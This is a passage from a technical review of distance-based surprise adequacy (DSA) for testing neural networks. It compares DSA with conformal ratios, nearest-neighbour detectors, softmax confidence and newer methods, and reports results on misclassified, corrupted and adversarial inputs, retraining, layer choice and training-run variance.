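The empty set for $x_3$ means that it fits neither class, and the two labels for $x_4$ mean that it fits both well enough. A single DSA value cannot distinguish these cases. For $x_4$, B also has the higher p-value, although the network predicts A.

The guarantees hold only if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Fog, a new camera or an attacker would break that assumption. A low p-value would still be a reason to look at the input, but the theorem would no longer limit how often the true label is missing from the prediction set.

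### Two older ratios

Conformal prediction had a nearest-neighbour ratio long before DSA. Shafer and Vovk give it as an example of a nonconformity measure. For an input $x$ with a proposed label $y$, it is

$$\frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example labelled } y}{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest example with another label}}.$$

*libconform v0.1.0* traces the measure to a 2005 book by Vovk and colleagues, among other works. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (2021) gives a standard example with the same formula.

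Both distances in the ratio are measured from the new input. If $y$ is the class that the network predicts and the distances are between activation traces, the ratio is the reciprocal of the trust score without its density filter. If predicted classes also replace the true labels, the ratio is DSA1. Ouyang and colleagues derived DSA1 by changing the starting point of DSA's second distance, but the formula was already more than ten years old.

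Gammerman and Vovk, who developed conformal prediction, note in *Hedging predictions in machine learning* that a letter shown to a system trained on digits would get very low credibility. Papernot and McDaniel later found this with a deep network. Gammerman and Vovk suggest trusting a prediction if its confidence is close to 100% and its credibility is at least about 5%. The letters shown to DkNN had an average credibility of 6%, so a tester following this rule would have trusted its predictions for many of them.

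The other forerunner is the nearest-neighbour data description of Tax and Duin, a method for one-class classification, in which all the training examples belong to one class and the task is to recognise anything that doesn't. If $N(z)$ is the training example nearest to $z$, the method accepts a new input $z$ when

$$\frac{\lVert z - N(z) \rVert}{\lVert N(z) - N(N(z)) \rVert} \le 1.$$

The second distance is measured from the neighbour, as in DSA, but to the neighbour's own nearest neighbour in the same class. A large gap around a point suggests that examples are sparse there, so a ratio above 1 means that the input lies in a sparser place than its neighbour.

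For the two-dimensional example, the data description uses only class A. The nearest class A trace to (0, 0) is (0, 3), so the second distance is 3:

| Input | DSA | Conformal ratio | Data description |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| $x_3$ | 10 | 0.91 | 13.3 |
| $x_4$ | 0.625 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

The data description is closer to DSA in construction. Neither score depends on the direction from an input to its neighbour, and both grow without limit as the input moves away. The conformal ratio, like DSA, uses a second class. The two scores must be close when DSA is low, but they differ greatly for an input like $x_3$.

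DSA measures the second distance to another class instead of the neighbour's own class, which makes it less sensitive to near-copies within a class. If the training set also contains a near-copy of the reference point, at (0, 0.1), the second distance in the data description falls from 3 to 0.1 and the score of $x_1$ rises from 0.33 to 10, while its DSA stays at 0.25. Even without near-copies, the data description rejects many ordinary inputs. An input passes only if it is at least as close to its neighbour as any other training example is. For points scattered evenly along a line, that is true about two-thirds of the time, however many training examples there are.

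Neither Kim et al. (2018) nor Kim et al. (2023) cites either ratio. Neither paper cites DkNN, although both cite other work by Papernot. The forerunner they name is a 2017 method by Feinman and colleagues that detects adversarial examples by estimating density, which LSA extends. Kim and colleagues may well have arrived at DSA's ratio independently.

### Leaving out the classes

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can also ignore classes. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, measure the distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest training example of any class, using the layer just before the output. They first divide each trace by its length, so that only its direction matters. The detector treats an input as out-of-distribution if this distance exceeds a threshold, which they set so that 95% of ordinary inputs pass. Setting the threshold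 this way requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

The value of $k$ was 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Kim and colleagues objected that distance alone cannot show whether an input is in a crowded region. A large $k$ addresses this, because the 50th-nearest trace is only slightly farther away than the nearest in a crowded region, but might be several times as far for an input with one isolated neighbour.

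On CIFAR-10, the method averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.946 over five sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.909 for softmax confidence and 0.865 for a score based on the Mahalanobis distance. The ImageNet results were less even:

| Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Distance to $k$-th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (nature) | 0.877 | 0.859 |
| SUN (scenes) | 0.809 | 0.801 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.798 | 0.741 |
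| Textures | 0.796 | 0.974 |
| Average | 0.820 | 0.844 |

The higher average comes entirely from the textures. On the other three sets, softmax confidence did better.

The method gained much more from training the network with contrastive learning, which pulls the traces of each class together. Its ImageNet average rose to 0.909, while the Mahalanobis score reached 0.801 on the same network. Sun and colleagues did not report softmax confidence for that network, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain was specific to nearest neighbours. The comparison dates from 2022 and includes no later detectors.

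Dividing each trace by its length cut the share of unfamiliar images that the ImageNet detector accepted from about 99% to 38%, when it accepted 95% of ordinary images. Sun and colleagues explain that ordinary images tend to produce longer traces than unfamiliar ones, and long traces can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. For instance, two traces of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 units apart, which is as far as each is from a trace of all zeros.

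This could matter for DSA, which doesn't normalize the length of traces. Dividing by $dist_b$ cancels a change of scale that affects the whole layer, but not a difference in length between individual traces. A tester could divide each trace by its length before computing DSA, but this would remove the only thing that distinguishes some unfamiliar inputs. In the two-dimensional example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ would both become (−1, 0), although one is 40 times as far from the origin as the other.

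A class-free score doesn't depend on the network's prediction, so it still has a value when the network predicts a class that is missing from the stored examples. It also works for networks that predict a quantity, such as a steering angle. However, it can't detect that an input is unusual for its predicted class. For $x_4$, a class-free score with $k = 1$ uses the distance to the nearest trace, which is 1.5 units away and belongs to class B. DSA uses the 2.5-unit distance to the nearest trace in the predicted class, A, which is a better indicator of whether the prediction is right.

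Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023), in *SENA*, keep the predicted class because they want to catch wrong predictions whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Their monitor measures the average distance from an input's trace to a selection of correctly classified training examples of the predicted class. It sets the threshold based on how far misclassified training examples of that class lie from the same selection.

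SENA identified wrong predictions better than softmax confidence in all 16 tests that mixed ordinary images with images of unknown classes. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as the unknown images, SENA had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.60 and softmax confidence had 0.33, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Ferreira and colleagues chose the thresholds for softmax confidence on the training data, where networks tend to be more confident than on new data, so some of the difference may come from the threshold rather than the score.

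### Combining neighbours with the network's output

The model by Xiong and colleagues that did better than the trust score on tabular data learns how much weight to give the neighbours and the network's output. It finds the $K$ nearest training examples in each class and converts each distance $d$ into a similarity, $e^{-d}$. With three classes and $K = 3$, this gives nine similarities. A small neural network, trained on labelled validation data, takes these similarities and the original network's three class probabilities and computes a new score for each class. The predicted class's score measures how far the prediction can be trusted.

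Xiong and colleagues also tested the two kinds of evidence separately on Adult, a dataset of census records. The version that used only the network's output did better than both the trust score and the version that used only neighbours. Nearest neighbours are therefore not always the better evidence, and a fixed formula such as DSA or the trust score cannot adapt when they are worse.

One drawback of this method is the number of weights it has to learn. The part that handles the similarities has one weight for every pairing of a class with a similarity, so with $K = 10$ it has 1,000 weights for ten classes and ten million for a thousand. The conversion $e^{-d}$ also discards information about very distant inputs. At 40 units, the similarity of $x_3$ to its nearest neighbour is practically zero, as it would be at 400. The model would then rely almost entirely on the network's output, which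 assigns class A a confidence of over 99%.

*Distance-Aware Test Input Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents DATIS, a method for choosing which test inputs to label. DSA is often used for the same task. DATIS first selects inputs by an uncertainty score based on their distances to the nearest training examples, then compares the selected inputs and removes those likely to reveal the same fault as another. In experiments on eight combinations of data and network, it outperformed 15 other methods, both at finding faults and at choosing data to improve the network.

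Ranking by DSA has no equivalent of that second step. If a test set contains ten nearly identical scrawls far from the training data, all ten can appear at the top of the list, and the tester then labels all ten to learn about one weakness. ROC-AUC and APFD don't penalise this, because they count each misclassified input separately.

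## How well does the score find misclassified, corrupted and adversarial inputs?

In most published comparisons, DSA finds misclassified inputs better than random selection does, but softmax confidence usually finds them better still. The main exceptions come from recent work on networks that classify computer code, where DSA was the best of seven scores on two tasks but often no better than random selection on a third.

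DSA is still a common baseline. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) uses DSA and LSA as baselines for ordering adversarial inputs, and *MetaSel* includes both, along with the score based on Mahalanobis distance.

### Transformers that classify code

In 2026, Asgari and colleagues tested 17 transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Other researchers had already fine-tuned each one for one of three tasks: deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing (clone detection), deciding whether code has a security vulnerability, or recognising technical debt (shortcuts that make code harder to maintain). The experiments counted any prediction that differed from the reference label as a failure, even if the input was ordinary.

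The tester in these experiments can label 200 inputs. Most strategies draw inputs at random, with probabilities that depend on a score, instead of choosing the top-ranked inputs. The table shows how many failures RHC sampling, one of the two most successful strategies, found with different scores, summarised over the models and 30 runs. DeepGini is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where the $p_i$ are the softmax probabilities, so it is highest when the probabilities are evenly spread.

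| Task | Models | Random selection | Softmax confidence | DeepGini | LSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 3 | 41 | 83 | 85 | 71 | 97 |
| Technical debt | 9 | 80 | 102 | 102 | 106 | 119 |
| Vulnerability detection | 5 | 77 | 92 | 92 | 78 | 68 |

Asgari and colleagues print a formula that measures both distances from the test input, so their DSA is DSA1 with a small constant added to the denominator.

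DSA led on clone detection, but its results varied widely. The middle half of them spanned 78 failures, compared with 4 for confidence. One of the three models was right 99% of the time, so it would get only about two of 200 random inputs wrong. DSA probably found many failures in the two weaker models and few in this one, while confidence found about 80 in each. A tester who doesn't yet know how good a model is might prefer confidence because its results varied less.

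The lead on technical debt may be related to the fact that seven of the nine models can give one piece of code several labels. Asgari and colleagues treated the most probable label as these models' prediction, so confidence is the probability of that label alone. A model can give that label a high probability and still get another label wrong, which would make its confidence a poorer guide than usual. Asgari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

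Vulnerability detection was hard for the models, whose accuracy on this two-class task was between 46% and 69%. DSA found fewer failures than random selection when used with either of the leading strategies, RHC sampling and DeepEST. Three other strategies found about 81 failures with DSA, slightly more than random selection. Asgari and colleagues point out that a small change to a program can introduce a critical error. Vulnerable code and its repaired version may therefore have almost the same activation trace, in which case the nearest training example would be weak evidence of which label is right.

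Confidence and margin (the gap between the two largest probabilities) had the best average ranks for finding failures across all tasks, all models and five labelling budgets from 50 to 800 inputs. DSA was competitive with them, while LSA and the Mahalanobis score ranked lower. Asgari and colleagues report that DeepSample, an earlier comparison on image classifiers, also ranked confidence first, DSA second and LSA third.

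They also used the scores to help estimate a model's overall accuracy from 200 labels. Random selection gave a typical error of 3.4 percentage points on both technical debt and vulnerability detection. Dividing the inputs into groups by DSA and sampling at random within each group reduced the error to 2.2 points on technical debt and 2.9 on vulnerability detection. Grouping helps whenever the groups have different error rates, even if the group with the highest DSA has the fewest errors, so DSA could improve the estimate on vulnerability detection despite being a poor guide to failures there. When they combined all the budgets, LSA and the Mahalanobis score ranked ahead of DSA for estimating accuracy.

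### Combining ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A newer method uses distances to training examples more fully than DSA does. In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues propose DuFP, which looks separately for inputs that fall between classes and inputs that are unusual for their predicted class. It takes traces from the last hidden layer, scales them to the same length and groups the training examples by true label. For a trace $z$ with $d$ numbers and a class $c$, it then estimates how densely that class's training traces surround $z$:

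$$\hat f(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d \, r_c(z)^d}.$$

Here $r_c(z)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest trace of the class, $k$ is a fixed fraction $\eta$ of the class's size, and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. Raising the distance to the power $d$ magnifies small differences. With 100 neurons, if an input is 10% farther from one class than from another, its density is almost 14,000 times lower for the farther class.

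DuFP multiplies each density by the share of training examples in that class, which gives the relative probability of each class. The ambiguity score compares the relative probability of the predicted class with that of the most probable other class. The atypicality score uses only the density of the predicted class, so it can be high even when no other class is nearly as probable. DuFP combines the two scores and ranks the inputs by the result. In the two-dimensional example, ambiguity should pick out $x_4$, which lies between the classes, and atypicality should pick out $x_3$, which is far from both.

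Li and colleagues measured error detection with APFD on six combinations of data and network, each tested with original, corrupted and adversarial inputs. DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of the 18 cases and the second best in the other four. Their version of DSA was among the 23 baselines, so it beat DuFP in at most four cases. The result suggests that distances between activations contain more information about errors than DSA's single ratio captures.

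In the largest earlier comparison, DSA did better than a random order on every test set, though worse than softmax confidence. Li and colleagues' statement that, according to earlier studies, coverage and surprise metrics "lack correlation with fault detection" is therefore too strong for DSA.

### Original and corrupted test sets

Weiss and Tonella's 2022 study made that comparison on four classification tasks, with two test sets for each. Three tasks used images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In the fourth, a transformer classified IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. For each task, one test set contained only the original inputs, and the other added an equal number of corrupted ones, such as blurred or noisy images and reviews with typing errors or wrong autocompletions.

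Random differences in training can change how well a score works, so Weiss and Tonella trained 100 networks for each task. They ranked each test set by DSA, from highest to lowest, and by 38 other methods. Only misclassified inputs counted as faults, whether or not they were corrupted, so this study too tested how well the rankings find errors rather than unfamiliar inputs. The table gives the average APFD and the accuracy on the half of each test set that they kept for evaluation in a separate experiment.

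| Test set | Accuracy | DSA | Softmax confidence | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original | 99.15% | 92.48% | 98.22% | 98.22% |
| MNIST, with corrupted | 93.68% | 69.73% | 88.09% | 87.80% |
| Fashion-MNIST, original | 90.15% | 76.71% | 86.42% | 86.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with corrupted | 72.17% | 71.48% | 72.26% | 72.36% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 69.16% | 61.17% | 70.81% | 70.89% |
| CIFAR-10, with corrupted | 64.74% | 57.93% | 68.79% | 68.90% |
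| IMDb, original | 83.72% | 66.20% | 73.52% | 73.52% |
| IMDb, with corrupted | 80.28% | 65.18% | 68.93% | 68.93% |
| Time to rank an MNIST test set | | 1,060 s | 1 s | 1 s |

The table gives times only for MNIST because Weiss and Tonella measured those on a machine that was doing nothing else. For the other tasks, they ran several experiments at once.

Softmax confidence and DeepGini both beat DSA on all eight test sets, and the difference was statistically significant with a large effect. DeepGini had no significant advantage over plain confidence. The two scores give identical results on the film reviews because there are only two classes. With a confidence of $p$, DeepGini then equals $2p(1-p)$, which falls steadily as $p$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so both scores put the inputs in the same order.

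The APFD values for CIFAR-10 are low partly because the network gets about 31% of its inputs wrong, and at that error rate even a perfect order reaches only 84.6%. Converting APFD to ROC-AUC with these error rates gives approximately 0.66 for DSA and 0.80 for softmax confidence on the original CIFAR-10 images, and about 0.93 and 0.99 on the original MNIST images.

Adding corrupted images widened the gap between DSA and confidence on MNIST but narrowed it on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, DSA's ROC-AUC fell to about 0.71, while confidence stayed at about 0.91. On Fashion-MNIST, the two were almost level, at about 0.80 and 0.81. The networks' accuracy may explain the difference. If the original images in the mixed set were as easy as before, the networks classified about 88% of the corrupted digits correctly, but only about 54% of the corrupted clothing. A score that responds to unfamiliarity will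 rank many corrupted digits high even though the networks classify them correctly. Ranking corrupted clothing high finds more errors, because the networks misclassify nearly half of it. Weiss and Tonella did not test this explanation.

DSA was the best of the surprise scores on all eight test sets, ahead of LSA and the Mahalanobis score. It did much worse when Weiss and Tonella chose inputs to fill as many buckets of the score's range as possible, which is closer to how its inventors had proposed using it. On the original MNIST images, this method had an APFD of roughly 65%, compared with 92% for taking the highest scores first. Covering the range means choosing many familiar inputs, which the network usually classifies correctly.

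### Earlier tests on ordinary images

In 2018, Kim and colleagues ran the first test of whether surprising images are harder to classify. They sorted the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images by surprise score and measured the network's accuracy on larger and larger sets, starting with the least surprising images. They then repeated this in the opposite order and compared both curves with the average of 20 random orders. Accuracy fell as they added images with higher scores. The test used the original images and their true labels, so it measured misclassification.

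In 2023, Kim and colleagues found that accuracy also fell as surprise rose on two more datasets, the house-number photographs and CIFAR-100. The relationship held for both a fairly accurate network, which got 92.51% of the house numbers right, and a CIFAR-100 network that was wrong about half the time. Their large-scale ImageNet test showed the same relationship, but it used LSA and the Mahalanobis score, not DSA.

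These curves show that DSA contains information about errors, but any score better than a random order would produce a downward slope. Kim and colleagues did not plot softmax confidence for comparison, so their curves don't show whether a tester gains anything by storing and searching the training traces.

Byun and colleagues made that comparison in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*. They trained four networks on MNIST and tested them on EMNIST, another collection of handwritten characters in the same format. The change of dataset reduced accuracy, in one network from 97.74% to 72.90%. They again counted misclassified images, so the experiment measured error on somewhat unfamiliar data.

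The evaluation compared DSA with two other scores. One was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which rises as the probabilities become more even. The other estimated Bayesian uncertainty by running each image through the network 100 times with dropout left on, which disables different neurons each time, and calculating the entropy of the averaged probabilities.

| Network | Test accuracy | Softmax entropy | Bayesian uncertainty | DSA, last layer | DSA, last two layers |
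|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.74% | 94.80 | 93.57 | 94.26 | 92.80 |
| B | 89.66% | 91.10 | 91.21 | 90.99 | 87.06 |
| C | 86.14% | 89.30 | 89.35 | 88.98 | 89.26 |
| D | 72.90% | 87.90 | 88.02 | 88.13 | 87.77 |

The numbers come from a modified APFD (average percentage of faults detected). Byun and colleagues plotted the errors found so far and divided the area under that curve by the area under the best possible curve, so a perfect order always scores 100. Random order scores a little over 50, depending on the error rate.

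DSA from the last layer scored within 0.6 points of softmax entropy on every network. Each row covers only one trained network, so differences that small could easily be chance.

This near tie is hard to reconcile with the clear defeat that Weiss and Tonella found on digits. The choice of neurons may explain the difference. Byun and colleagues used only the last one or two layers because longer traces were too demanding for their computer, while Weiss and Tonella's MNIST traces had 1,600 numbers. Traces taken near the output may contain much the same information as the softmax probabilities, so the two scores would tend to agree. The test images also differed, which could explain part of the gap.

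### Adversarial examples

DSA's highest figures come from experiments on adversarial examples. Kim and colleagues (2018) applied five attacks to the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, making 10,000 altered images per attack. FGSM changes all the pixels in a single step. BIM-A and BIM-B are two versions of a method that takes many smaller steps. JSMA concentrates its changes on a few influential pixels, and C&W searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image.

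For each attack, they trained a detector on 1,000 original images and 1,000 altered ones. They then tested it on the remaining 9,000 of each. The detector was a logistic regression whose only input was the image's DSA, computed from all the neurons in the network. These were the ROC-AUC values:

| Network | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.983 | 0.994 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
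| CIFAR-10 | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

DSA from individual layers gave higher values in many cases.

Although a separate detector was trained for each attack, the ROC-AUC values mostly reflect DSA itself. A logistic regression on a single number can learn only whether high or low values are suspicious and how quickly suspicion rises, so it can only keep or reverse DSA's ranking of the images. The separate training is an advantage when someone has to choose a threshold. These detectors could learn a suitable one from 1,000 examples of the attack they would face, whereas a defender usually doesn't know which attack to expect.

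In this experiment, every altered image was a positive case and every original image was a negative case, whether or not the network classified it correctly. On MNIST, the network still classified 18.88% of the JSMA images and 11.65% of the FGSM images correctly. The experiment therefore tested how well the score detects alteration, which is closer to unfamiliarity than to error.

The difference is large on CIFAR-10, where the network misclassified 17.73% of the original images. If every attack succeeded, a score that gave all wrong predictions the same value and all right ones lower values would have a ROC-AUC of only about 0.91 in this experiment, because it would not separate altered images from misclassified originals. DSA reached 0.928 against C&W, so it must have reflected something about the altered images besides the wrong label.

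Adversarial images were harder to detect on CIFAR-100. In 2023, Kim and colleagues trained their detectors on 1% of the images, using DSA from one late layer. The ROC-AUC values were 0.86 for C&W, 0.64 for FGSM, 0.60 for BIM-B and 0.53 for BIM-A, which is close to guessing. The BIM-A value may be low mainly because the attack had little effect, since the network still classified 44.36% of the BIM-A images correctly, compared with 50.54% of the originals. The network classified none of the C&W images correctly, and DSA detected those best.

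Neither of these papers by Kim and colleagues compared DSA with softmax confidence on adversarial examples, and Weiss and Tonella argue that such a comparison would be unfair to DSA. Most attacks make the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so they tend to stop when the wrong class is only slightly more probable than the right one. Both classes then have fairly high probabilities, which DeepGini and softmax confidence detect easily. DeepGini's APFD on MNIST with adversarial examples was above 98% in the experiments that introduced it, but 87.80% with corrupted digits in Weiss and Tonella's tests. Weiss and Tonella chose corrupted inputs partly for this reason, and partly because attacks made by studying a network's internal workings are a poor model of the inputs it will receive in use.

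Kim and colleagues used attacks designed to change the predicted label, with no attempt to keep DSA low. An attacker who knows that a defender checks activation traces can try to imitate those too, as Papernot and McDaniel did when they attacked their own nearest-neighbour method. High ROC-AUC values against these attacks do not show how well DSA would detect adversarial inputs from an attacker who expects it.

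### Choosing inputs for retraining

DSA compares better with the output-based scores when the aim is to improve a network. Weiss and Tonella selected inputs from one half of each test set, added them to the training data, retrained the network and measured its accuracy on the other half. This measures neither unfamiliarity nor error directly, but how useful the chosen inputs are as training data. The figures show how many percentage points of accuracy each score gained over random selection when both halves included corrupted inputs:

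| Data | DSA | Softmax confidence | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.41 | 1.44 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| IMDb | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

DSA did best of the three at choosing film reviews for retraining, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point. It had been worse than both of the others at finding misclassified reviews. Over all the tasks, Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DSA and the simple output-based scores. DSA still compared better with those scores here than it did at finding errors, which makes sense if unfamiliar inputs are useful for retraining.

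A small experiment by Byun and colleagues is consistent with this. They added 600 EMNIST images to the training data of each of four digit-recognition networks. Choosing the images by last-layer DSA gave higher accuracy than choosing them by softmax entropy on all four networks, and accuracy at least as high as choosing them at random. They did not repeat the training enough to test the differences statistically, and they call the result preliminary.

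The best-known retraining figure is a 77.5% gain in accuracy, reported in the abstract of the 2018 paper by Kim and colleagues. They grouped adversarial images into four overlapping ranges of surprise, from the lowest quarter of the scale to all of it up to a ceiling. For each range, they trained the network for five more passes on 100 randomly chosen images, then measured its accuracy on all the adversarial images of the same type. They repeated this 20 times.

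The 77.5% relative gain comes from MNIST images altered by FGSM, with DSA as the score. Average accuracy was 15.60% after retraining on the narrowest range and 27.69% after retraining on the widest. The difference is only 12 percentage points, and the network still got nearly three-quarters of the images wrong. The paper's text gives the second figure as 28.69%, which would make the relative gain 84%, but this is evidently a misprint because the results table has 27.69%.

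Drawing at random from the whole range is almost the same as drawing at random from all the adversarial images, since it leaves out only those above the ceiling. The experiment shows that retraining on the least surprising images alone can be harmful, but it had no separate group of images chosen without DSA, so it doesn't show that choosing images by DSA is better than ignoring it.

When Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment for their 2023 article, the same comparison showed a rise from 24.57% to 28.86%, a relative gain of about 17%. The widest range did best in 39 of 66 combinations of data, attack and score, more than the 16 or 17 expected if the range made no difference. But most of the effects were small, and some were in the opposite direction. On CIFAR-100 images altered by BIM-A, retraining reduced accuracy from 44.36% to 41.30% with the narrowest DSA range and to 39.71% with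 the widest.

Kim and colleagues were once more confident, but now advise against using surprise alone to guide retraining. They explain that a high score suggests the training set contained nothing quite like the input, but that other inputs may improve the network more.

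## How much do the layer, the training data and the training run matter, and what does the score cost?

DSA can detect altered images well in one layer of a network and poorly in another. In 2018, Kim and colleagues followed their adversarial test on all neurons with the same test on each of the CIFAR-10 network's 11 layers separately. These are the ROC-AUC values for six of the layers, with the all-neuron values for comparison:

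| Layer | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation layer 1 | 0.650 | 0.623 | 0.616 | 0.739 | 0.791 |
| Activation layer 3 | 0.833 | 0.685 | 0.735 | 0.799 | 0.842 |
| Activation layer 5 | 0.815 | 0.703 | 0.833 | 0.822 | 0.852 |
| Activation layer 6 | 0.717 | 0.709 | 0.712 | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Activation layer 7 | 0.710 | 0.714 | 0.815 | 0.899 | 0.930 |
| Activation layer 8 (deepest) | 0.704 | 0.707 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.945 |
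| All neurons | 0.768 | 0.729 | 0.717 | 0.890 | 0.928 |

For C&W, the values rise from 0.791 in the first layer to 0.945 in the deepest. For FGSM, they peak at 0.833 in the third activation layer and fall to 0.704 in the deepest. For BIM-B, they drop sharply at the sixth activation layer, then reach their maximum at the eighth.

The difference between C&W and FGSM may come from how each attack alters an image. C&W makes very small changes, so the altered image is almost the same as the original in the first layer, and the difference grows in later layers until the prediction changes. FGSM changes every pixel, which probably leaves an unusual texture that early and middle layers represent. By the deepest layer, the activations may look typical of the wrong class. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

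They wrote that single layers gave much more accurate detectors than all the neurons together. The best layer did so for BIM-B and FGSM, but its gain was less than 0.02 for JSMA and C&W, and for BIM-A all the neurons together did better than any single layer. Picking the best layer also requires knowing the attack. A tester who picked the third activation layer because it was best for FGSM would get 0.842 for C&W, well below the 0.928 from using every neuron.

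The choice of layer mattered much less on MNIST. Every layer reached at least 0.97 for every attack, and the deepest hidden layer was not the best choice for any of them.

Kim and colleagues concluded in 2018 that DSA works better with deeper layers. In their 2023 article, they tested more networks and found no strong evidence for this. The deepest layer was best in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, attack and surprise score, though that count includes LSA and the Mahalanobis score as well as DSA.

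The layer may also explain why DSA ranked CIFAR-10 images so differently from the other two surprise scores in that article. The comparison used the sixth activation layer, where LSA detected BIM-B almost perfectly (ROC-AUC 0.996) but was no better than guessing on C&W (0.503). DSA scored 0.656 on BIM-B and 0.799 on C&W. The weak correlation between the scores might not appear in another layer of the same network.

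DkNN avoids choosing a layer by counting neighbours in every layer. A tester can also use every layer in DSA by joining the layers' activations into one long trace, but some layers then influence the distance much more than others.

### Scale and number of neurons

Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over all the neurons in the trace, so a layer with more neurons or larger activations counts for more. If a trace joins a layer of 1,000 neurons to a layer of 10, and two inputs differ by 1 on every neuron, the small layer contributes 10 of the 1,010 units of squared distance, or about 1%. If its activations were ten times larger, it would contribute half.

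Neurons that have nothing to do with the class push all the scores towards 1. In the two-dimensional example, $x_1$ has a $dist_a$ of 1 and a $dist_b$ of 4, and $x_4$ has a $dist_a$ of 2.5 and the same $dist_b$. Suppose the tester adds irrelevant neurons that contribute 48 to every squared distance. The DSA of $x_1$ becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{1 + 48}}{\sqrt{16 + 48}} = \frac{7}{8} = 0.875,$$

and the DSA of $x_4$ becomes about 0.92. The scores were 0.25 and 0.625 before. The order is still right, but only because the example adds exactly the same amount to every distance. Real irrelevant neurons would add slightly different amounts, which could easily reverse two scores that are so close together.

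One remedy is to standardise each neuron's activation by subtracting its average over the training set and dividing by its standard deviation. All neurons then have about the same influence, whichever layer they belong to. But a neuron whose activation hardly varies gets as much weight as one that distinguishes cats from dogs.

A tester can instead drop the neurons that vary least. In 2023, Kim and colleagues removed neurons whose variance over the training set was below a threshold, which made little difference to DSA. In a 128-neuron layer of the house-number network, keeping 42 neurons changed the ROC-AUC by less than 0.002 for every attack. In a CIFAR-10 layer, keeping 71 of 128 neurons raised the ROC-AUC from 0.656 to 0.675 for BIM-B but lowered it from 0.799 to 0.762 for C&W.

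The small effect is expected, because a neuron that hardly varies adds little to a Euclidean distance. The main benefit for DSA is that shorter traces take less memory and time. The number of neurons a given threshold keeps depends on the layer's scale. A threshold of 0.01 kept 127 of the 128 neurons in the house-number layer, 4 of 128 in the MNIST layer and none in the CIFAR-10 layer.

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the neurons' activations with weighted combinations of them, ordered from most to least variable. Keeping every combination leaves the distances unchanged. Dropping the least variable ones shortens the traces and usually changes the distances only slightly, but a combination that varies little overall might be the one that separates two similar classes.

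### Stray training examples

A single unusual training example can give very strange inputs a low DSA. The input $x_3$ at (−40, 0) has a DSA of 10 because the nearest class A trace is 40 units away. Suppose the training set also contains a badly corrupted image that the network classifies as A, with the trace (−39, 0). This image becomes the reference point for $x_3$, at a distance of 1. The class B trace nearest to this image is 43 units away, so the DSA of $x_3$ falls from 10 to 1/43, or about 0.02, which is far below the score of $x_1$, an ordinary input.

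The outlier lowers the score both by shortening $dist_a$ and by having a very large $dist_b$. Because its $dist_b$ is so large, it affects inputs over a wide area. An input could be more than 10 units from the outlier and still score no higher than $x_1$, which is 1 unit from its own reference point.

A mislabelled example can do similar harm, but only if the network has learned the wrong label, since DSA groups examples by predicted class.

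Weiss and colleagues proposed three ways of using only part of the training set. They wanted mainly to save time, but the methods treat outliers differently:

- Uniform sampling picks training examples at random, so the sample has roughly the same distribution as the full set.
- Least-surprising-first sampling computes LSA for the training examples and keeps those with the lowest scores in each predicted class.
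- Near-duplicate removal discards examples until no two in the same predicted class have traces closer than a chosen distance $\epsilon$.

If the tester keeps a third of the examples, uniform sampling has a one in three chance of keeping the outlier at (−39, 0). Sampling the least surprising examples first would almost certainly remove it. Removing near-duplicates would keep it, because it has no near neighbours, and would therefore make outliers a larger share of the sample than of the original set.

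Sampling the least surprising examples first can leave out useful ones too. Correctly labelled images at the edge of a class also have high LSA, and without them, ordinary test images near that edge look more surprising than they should.

Near-duplicate removal takes more work to set up. The tester controls the sample size only indirectly, by choosing $\epsilon$, and may have to try several values to get the right size. The worst-case running time also grows with the square of the number of training examples, but the removal only has to run once for each trained network.

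### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random weights, and dropout adds more randomness, so two networks with the same design and data end up with different activation traces. Weiss and colleagues measured how much this matters by training the same small network on MNIST 100 times.

For each network, they computed DSA and LSA for the 10,000 original test images and for two altered versions of the test set. One version contained adversarial images made with FGSM. The other contained more realistic corruptions, such as changed contrast or extra marks on the picture. As in the 2018 test, every altered image counted as a positive case, so the experiment measured the detection of unfamiliar images and not of errors. These were the ROC-AUC values over the 100 networks:

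| Altered images | DSA, mean | DSA, standard deviation | LSA, mean | LSA, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.971 | 0.008 | 0.924 | 0.014 |
| Corrupted | 0.835 | 0.003 | 0.779 | 0.008 |

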